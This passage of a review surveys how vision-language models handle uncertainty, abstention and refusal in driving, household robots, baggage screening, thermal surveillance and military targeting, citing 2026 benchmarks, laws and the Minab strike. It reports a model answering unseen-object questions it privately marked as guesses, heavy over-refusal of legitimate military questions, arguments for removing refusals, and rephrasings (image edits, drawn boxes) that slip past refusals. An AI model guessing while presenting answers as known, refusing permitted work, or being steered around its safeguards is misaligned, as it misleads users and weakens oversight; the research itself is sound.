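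*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study that also examined confidence. It tested five models with up to 10 billion parameters on camera images with added glare, fog, blur or obstructions on the lens. The table shows how glare affected three of the models on questions about street scenes. Higher AUROC and lower ECE are better.

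| Model | Accuracy, clear | Accuracy, glare | AUROC, clear | AUROC, glare | ECE, clear | ECE, glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% | 29.5% | 0.670 | 0.600 | 0.495 | 0.634 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% | 36.4% | 0.616 | 0.549 | 0.238 | 0.220 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% | 45.1% | 0.517 | 0.552 | 0.191 | 0.219 |

Qwen got worse on all three measures. DriveFusionQA, a driving model, became slightly more accurate and better calibrated, but its uncertainty became less useful for finding mistakes. Alpamayo, a driving VLA from Nvidia, showed the opposite pattern. A developer who checked only accuracy or ECE could miss a problem that affects driving. A method that emphasises the relevant parts of the image raised Alpamayo's accuracy on driving-theory questions by about seven points, but made its confidence less reliable.

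### Robots that answer without having looked

Unlike a chatbot given a single picture, a robot can sometimes move to get missing evidence, but it then has to judge when it has seen enough. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, asked 50 people to write questions for a household robot and found that 32.4 per cent of the questions lacked information the robot would need. Their test, AbstainEQA, pairs 1,636 such questions with 1,636 answerable ones about ordinary indoor video.

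The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined to answer 42.79 per cent of the unanswerable questions, compared with 91.17 per cent for people. It declined 86.3 per cent when the information wasn't in the video, but only 4.4 per cent when a question could refer to several objects. Telling a robot to pick up "the hot bottle" would be ambiguous in the same way if two bottles were hot.

Telling models when to abstain made them decline more questions of both kinds, answerable and unanswerable. With one instruction, Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 75.9 per cent of unanswerable questions, up from 28.6, but the share of its abstentions that were justified fell from 76.9 to 56.8 per cent. Declining every question would have scored 50 per cent. Fine-tuning produced much better scores, but recall was the same, 83.3 per cent, when the researchers replaced the training images with random ones. The model had learned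 which wordings tend to be unanswerable. That is little help when the same question is answerable in one room and not in another.

Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, found a similar problem with instructions to act. They paired photographs from robot datasets with 6,069 instructions that a robot shouldn't carry out as worded, such as fetching an object that isn't there. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google designed for robots, declined 16.5 per cent of them. GPT-5.4 sometimes planned to squeeze or lift an object to learn something its sensors couldn't measure. When the prompt included an abstention policy and examples, the Gemini model declined 93.6 per cent of a smaller set. But the test contained no instructions that the robot should carry out, so it couldn't measure how often models wrongly decline.

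The most recent evidence comes from *Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 models as they explored real indoor scenes through ordinary photographs. Each model could take up to 40 steps, with access to only its starting view and its eight most recent pictures. It then answered several questions or replied that it couldn't determine the answer. The researchers made some questions unanswerable by hiding every view of an object.

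Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 74.0 per cent, but it declined none of the unanswerable questions. In 37.4 per cent of its episodes, it noted that it had never seen an object and answered anyway. In one such note, it wrote "table never seen, so Q2 and Q3 are guesses". GPT-6.1 Terra declined 84.1 per cent of the unanswerable questions. It scored only 55.1 per cent overall because it also declined many answerable ones, often after the relevant picture had dropped out of its memory.

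The scoring explains why guessing paid off:

score = (1 − u) × a × s + u × r

Here *u* is the share of questions that are unanswerable, *a* is the share of answerable questions the model attempts, *s* is its score on those attempts and *r* is the share of unanswerable questions it declines. Opus attempted every answerable question and scored 79.2 per cent, while Terra attempted 60.8 per cent of them and scored 87.1 per cent on those attempts. Only about 6.5 per cent of the questions were unanswerable, so declining them added little to the overall score.

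If 32.4 per cent of the questions were unanswerable, as in Wu and colleagues' survey, and the models behaved the same way, Opus would score about 54 per cent and Terra about 63. The comparison is rough because many of the survey's questions were vague or subjective. The formula also treats a wrong answer as no worse than declining, which is unsuitable for a robot that might spill hot water on someone. Software that read Opus's notes could have stopped the robot, because they contained the warning. With only the final answers, it would have acted on guesses.

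### Building in a way to stop

These results support enforcing hard limits on the robot's movement from outside the model, so that a misread image can't change them. A distance limit is the easiest to enforce, but a developer could also add a heat limit that stops the gripper from closing on anything above a set temperature. That would require calibrated temperature readings, because the colours in *Safe-Night VLA* show only which areas are relatively warm.

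A robot can also check its sensors against each other. A box that appears in the colour picture and the depth map but gives off no matching heat may be a reflection. Leaving this comparison to a VLM would be risky. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on road scenes recorded in real-world bad weather by camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged correctly whether the sensors agreed 82.4 per cent of the time, but identified the most reliable sensor only 27.7 per cent of the time. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 28.4 and 40.1 per cent.

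When caution was the correct answer, Gemini and Qwen both chose it more than 99 per cent of the time, but a model that always chose caution would do as well on those questions. They were much worse at judging whether a particular path was safe, where Gemini scored 72.3 per cent and Qwen 60.3 per cent. Ordinary software could compare the sensors' measurements directly and alert the planner when they conflict. It still might not be able to identify which sensor was wrong, so the robot needs a safe way to respond to the conflict.

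The right response depends on what is missing and what the robot is doing. If the thermal image goes black before the robot reaches for a bottle, it can keep its arm still and request a new image. If it is already holding the bottle, it may need to put it down at a place it has already checked. If two bottles are hot, the robot should ask which one the user wants. If the filter keeps blocking the same movement, the robot should back its arm away and try another approach a limited number of times before calling a person for help.

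Developers should test these responses on safe tasks as well as dangerous ones, because people may switch off a robot's protections if it stops too often. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three learned filters fairly by setting them to miss the same share of hazards, then counting the safe actions each one blocks. In a simple task with a ball standing in for the robot, the filter whose image encoding best preserved information about the obstacle blocked about half as many safe actions as the other two.

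## Surveillance and military use

In surveillance and military work, a person usually decides what to do with a model's output, whereas a robot may act on it directly. That person may be checking bags all day, or may have no other view of the scene. Researchers have tested accuracy in these settings much more than refusal, calibration or abstention.

### Prohibited items in baggage X-rays

In *STING-BEE*, Velayudhan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM to find prohibited items in baggage. They packed and scanned bags to produce 46,642 X-ray images with captions, then used them to fine-tune a model based on LLaVA-1.5. On about 39,000 questions with four options each, STING-BEE got 52.8 per cent right, compared with 41.9 per cent for LLaVA-1.5 without the training. On misleading questions it scored only 27.8 per cent, barely above guessing.

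These exact figures should be treated with caution. In all seven question categories, STING-BEE's score is higher than a rival's by a whole number of percentage points, to two decimal places, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

STING-BEE can also miss the most dangerous item in a bag. In one published example, it detects a battery but not an explosive. Velayudhan and colleagues argue that detecting any threat is enough to have the bag searched. But many passengers carry batteries, so this works only if staff search every bag that contains one.

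Wen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *OneFocus*, trained a newer model on 52,124 scans, 3,000 of them synthetic. They tested it on questions about baggage and on naming the prohibited items in three collections of scans, including their own, MMXray. The table gives F1 scores (1 is perfect) for the naming tests.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | F1, MMXray | F1, PIDray | F1, OPIXray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
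| OneFocus | 72.8% | 0.660 | 0.295 | 0.294 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no baggage training | 56.9% | 0.461 | 0.226 | 0.208 |
| STING-BEE | 47.8% | 0.353 | 0.087 | 0.119 |

OneFocus did less than half as well on PIDray and OPIXray as on its own collection. Those two are probably harder, since PIDray contains deliberately hidden items and OPIXray requires a model to tell similar blades apart. Qwen2.5-VL, which had no baggage training, also did worse on them, by a similar proportion. An unfamiliar scanner may still explain part of OneFocus's drop.

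STING-BEE's result on PIDray is also hard to reconcile with the F1 of 0.347 that its developers reported on three outside collections, since about three-quarters of those scans came from PIDray. The two teams may have used different prompts or averaged the scores differently. An airport would need to run its own test before relying on either figure.

The main results for both models also omit the share of dangerous items missed, which is the figure that matters most to an airport. An F1 of 0.30 could describe a model that finds 90 per cent of prohibited items but is right in only 18 per cent of its alarms, or one that finds 18 per cent of the items and is right in 90 per cent of its alarms. The first would give staff many false alarms to check, while the second would let most of the items through.

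False alarms are also hard to estimate from these tests, because only 949 of Velayudhan and colleagues' scans contain no threat. If one bag in 1,000 contained a prohibited item, a model that caught 90 per cent of these items and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the other bags would raise about 55 false alarms for each correct one.

Some threats can be recognised only from a combination of items. In *Falcon*, Michael, Alansari and colleagues (2026) scanned bags containing harmless versions of bomb parts, and report that existing models learn what the parts look like but struggle to judge the danger they pose together. Experts gave each scan a risk score, which could stay high when a part seemed to be missing, because the part might be hidden behind something else. A well-calibrated model would need the same caution. Human screeners can reduce this uncertainty by comparing views from above and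 from the side, but according to *Can a Second-View Image Be a Language?* (2025), models for baggage X-rays still lack explicit reasoning across the two views.

The published results for STING-BEE and OneFocus cover accuracy but not refusal or calibration. This gap matters for OneFocus because Wen and colleagues retrained its whole language model, which could have changed what it refuses.

### Thermal cameras as a privacy measure

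Some developers promote thermal cameras as a way to monitor public places without recording faces. *Thermal-Only Crowd Counting with Deployment-Time Privacy Protection* (Qian, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that counts people from thermal images alone. The system isn't a vision-language model, but a similar camera could supply images to one.

The system estimates a depth map from the thermal image and feeds it to a generative model that normally turns depth maps into photographs. It uses that model's internal features after one step to improve the count, without producing a finished photograph. Further steps made the counts worse because, according to the paper, they make the picture more convincing but less faithful to the scene, which is the same weakness that affects translated radar images.

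Qian and colleagues used ordinary photographs in training, but the installed system doesn't need them. They say this reduces the risk to privacy but doesn't guarantee privacy, since thermal images can still reveal something about people. Both of their evaluation metrics measure counting error, so the results don't show how easily someone could identify a person in the images. Thermal cameras also work in complete darkness, so a city that installed them could watch places at night where an ordinary camera would record almost nothing.

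### Matching people without training on people

Hiding faces may not be enough to prevent identification. Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo (2025), in *Emergent AI Surveillance*, studied image-search models of the kind police might use to find a particular car or bag in hours of video. They trained one version of CLIP on objects and people from web videos and another on the same source with all the people removed. They then tested whether each version could use a picture of a person to find other pictures of the same person.

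The table gives mean average precision, which is higher when the correct matches are nearer the top of the search results. CUHK03 and Market-1501 contain low-resolution images like those from surveillance cameras.

| Test images | Original CLIP | Trained with people | Trained without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web videos (YouTube-VIS) | 68.3% | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| CUHK03 | 22.9% | 34.7% | 33.8% |
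| Market-1501 | 14.7% | 26.3% | 23.5% |

Removing people from the training data made little difference. A model that learns to tell cars apart seems to learn skills that also help it tell people apart. The original CLIP's earlier training on web images, many of which show people, doesn't fully explain the result, because a version trained from scratch without people still scored 78.4 per cent on the web videos and 19.6 per cent on CUHK03.

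The models could also match people without using their faces. On CUHK03, the model trained without people scored 25.6 per cent from upper clothing alone and 18.5 per cent from bags alone. This matching works less well when people change clothes, but it could be enough to follow someone through a station for an afternoon.

Nguyen and colleagues did not test infrared images. A thermal image loses the colour and print of clothing but keeps the outline of a body, a coat or a rucksack. Matching images of the same person would probably be harder, though perhaps not hard enough to make the images anonymous. Researchers could test this with existing datasets such as RegDB, which contains ordinary and thermal images of the same people.

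The researchers tested two safeguards. One uses a detector to find people and keeps them out of the searchable index. The other trains the model to represent pictures of the same person as if they were unrelated. Together they cut the score for matching people in the web videos from 86.8 to 1.7 per cent, while the score for other objects fell from 89.9 to 82.0 per cent. When the second safeguard was used alone, searches using only part of a person restored some of the matching ability.

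The first safeguard could be weaker on thermal images. If the detector mistakes a person for another object, that person stays in the index. VLMs undercount people in thermal street scenes, and a detector might make similar mistakes. A safeguard tested only on photographs could therefore leave some people searchable.

### Whether models refuse to identify people in infrared images

Developers of VLMs often rely on refusals to protect privacy. According to *MMPB* (2025), a test of how well models recognise particular people and things, developers train models such as GPT-4V, Claude and Gemini to avoid identifying people. No published study seems to have tested whether these refusals carry over to infrared images.

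Refusals are already inconsistent on ordinary pictures. *VISTA* (2026) tested six models with questions about pictures of people from five demographic groups. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 49.1 to 64.7 per cent of the time, depending on the group, and Qwen2-VL refused 35.4 to 50.8 per cent of the time. The other four models refused at most 2.2 per cent of the time for any group.

Whether a model refuses also depends on the form of the request. In *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), two models consistently refused to judge from a photograph whether someone was gay or straight, but almost always agreed to edit a photograph so that the person would look "gay" or "straight". Refusal rates are also low when models have to draw a box instead of writing an answer. A surveillance system could have a model mark the same person in every frame instead of identifying them, which may be less likely to trigger a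 refusal.

An infrared test would have to distinguish a model that refuses to answer from one that can't. *MMPB* notes that a model may answer "Unknown" because of a safety rule, or because the angle, lighting or resolution leaves it unsure. Both reasons could apply when a thermal image of a face is blurred.

The scoring rule in *MultiPriv* (2025), a test of privacy-related requests, would help because it counts a reply as a refusal only if the model clearly declines. A wrong guess at someone's identity counts as an attempt. A tester could also ask the model to match cars or dogs across the same pairs of infrared images. If it matched those well but declined to match people, the refusal would be more likely to reflect its safety training.

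### Refusals on military questions

In June 2026, the US president directed the armed forces and national security agencies to speed up their use of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Two recent studies measured how often language models refuse military questions, but neither used images.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contains 519 multiple-choice questions based on the US law of war manual, Marine Corps material on the rules of engagement and a military ethics regulation. One question is about the limits on an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the expected harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and that the attackers must take feasible precautions.

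Most of the models refused no questions, and the highest refusal rate was 1.7 per cent, or nine questions, for Qwen 3 Next 80B. (The text gives the number of models as 21, but the results list 20.) The researchers had screened the questions to avoid violence, which probably kept refusals low. Accuracy ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 per cent, so the best models got about 24 questions wrong.

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) chose questions in the opposite way, by having US Army veterans write 221 questions that soldiers might commonly ask and that a model was likely to refuse. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The table shows some of the 31 public models. A deflection is a vague reply or a change of subject.

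| Model | Refused | Deflected | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.8% | 6.2% | 66.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 33.5% | 6.5% | 46.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 41.6% | 0.3% | 58.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 3.0% | 42.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 83.3% | 0.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.2% | 0.6% | 4.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 98.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet also gave a blank reply to 12.8 per cent of the questions, which the researchers attribute to filters outside the model. Reasoning doesn't reliably make a model more or less cautious. It doubled Grok's refusal rate, but a reasoning version of Qwen3.5-9B refused harmful pictures less often than the ordinary version.

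The choice of questions explains most of the difference between the studies. GPT-5 Mini refused none of the questions in ARMOR 2025 but 94.7 per cent of those from the veterans. Either figure alone would give a buyer a very misleading idea of how the model behaves.

Specialised training doesn't always weaken refusal, although the evidence here is from one model trained on text. EdgeRunner 20B, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fine-tuned for military use, refused 96.7 per cent of the veterans' questions, compared with 97.0 per cent for the original. Developers, including FitzGerald and colleagues, have also removed refusals from models for military users.

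Both studies treat every refusal as a failure because their questions are all meant to be legitimate, so a model that never refused anything would get a perfect refusal score in both. Neither includes a matching set of unlawful requests that a model should refuse, so they can't show whether a model distinguishes lawful from unlawful requests.

### When a refusal protects people and when it endangers them

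A soldier who finds a suspicious device beside a road might ask a model what it could be, and a refusal could leave the soldier without help when it is most needed. FitzGerald and colleagues argue that violence is part of military work and that soldiers often need to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. They want closed military models never to refuse.

If an officer asks for a plan to attack a village in revenge for an ambush, answering could help someone commit a war crime. Johns and colleagues also regard refusing lawful requests as dangerous, but they want models to keep refusing prohibited ones. They recommend a separate program that checks answers against military rules and passes doubtful cases to a person.

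Much of the disagreement is about who else would stop an unlawful request. A public chatbot can't verify that a user is a soldier, so caution about questions on explosives is reasonable. A model on a closed military network has known users, and commanders and military lawyers can review what they do. A refusal adds less protection there, but it could still matter when people are acting too fast to review requests properly. Removing every refusal seems hard to justify without evidence that the other checks work at that speed.

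Sensor images make unlawful requests harder to recognise, because a request can sound lawful and the image may not show why it isn't. For example, an officer might ask a model to mark the vehicles in a thermal image for an attack. If one is an ambulance, its painted red cross may be invisible to the thermal camera. The model would therefore need to abstain, or at least warn that a thermal image can't rule out protected vehicles.

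There is little reason to assume that current models would do this reliably. They refuse less often when asked to mark regions, and even GPT-6.1 Sol rarely placed boxes accurately in large radar scenes. Agents that declined when satellite data were missing often relied on altered readings. Adversaries can also deceive infrared and satellite-image models, as *GeoThreat* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates for satellite images. Johns and colleagues say that their test doesn't cover sensor uncertainty or deception, so a high score on it doesn't show that a model is ready to act on its own.

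### The school strike in Minab

An accurate reading of an image can still lead to a terrible mistake if the image is out of date. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes the role of Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, which helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

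According to press reports citing US officials, outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI were to blame for the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

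These accounts contain no sign that a sensor failed or that a VLM misread an image. If the explanation about outdated intelligence is right, better recognition of buildings might not have helped, because the information about how people were using the site was wrong. A tool that suggests targets should therefore show the date of each piece of evidence and not recommend a strike when the evidence is too old.

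A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many people may have worked in parallel, so this doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. But requiring human approval gives little protection if the approver has no time to check the evidence or no newer source to check it against.

### What the rules require

The US Department of Defense sets its main policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't necessarily mean a person must approve each attack. The directive also requires realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. If a weapon can't complete an attack as its commander and operator intend, it must stop or seek further input from the operator, which is close to a requirement to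 abstain.

The directive also calls for new tests when a system's operating state changes. Replacing an ordinary camera with a thermal one seems like a good reason to test again. But the directive covers weapon systems, so it may not apply to a VLM that only describes images to an analyst. There is also no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

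The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for civilian surveillance. It bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person, preventing an imminent terrorist attack or finding a suspect in certain serious crimes. Police normally need approval from a court or an independent authority to use an exception. The Act also bans systems that infer characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, with limited exceptions.

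For other permitted uses of remote biometric identification, at least two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for police and border control. It is one of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which an amendment postponed to December 2027 at the earliest (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

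The Act's definition of biometric data covers physical, physiological and behavioural characteristics and isn't limited to visible light. A system that identified people from thermal images of their faces could therefore fall under these rules. It is less clear whether the rules cover matching people by their coats and bags. Nguyen and colleagues studied a separate EU law on police data and concluded that such matching involves personal data but probably doesn't count as biometric identification. If so, a system could follow someone between cameras without triggering the strictest protections.

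The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The same thermal model could therefore face strict rules under the Act when used in a railway station but be exempt when used on a military drone, although the laws of war would still apply to the drone's use.

States are still far from agreeing on international rules specifically for autonomous weapons. The 128 states that belong to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons met in Geneva in November 2026. Halfway through the meeting, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the states did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). JURIST's *UN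 arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia.

The conference agreed to start working towards international rules on autonomous weapons (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and the states left open whether it will be legally binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, November 2026). For now, each country largely decides for itself how much testing a weapon needs before it can select targets from thermal or radar images.
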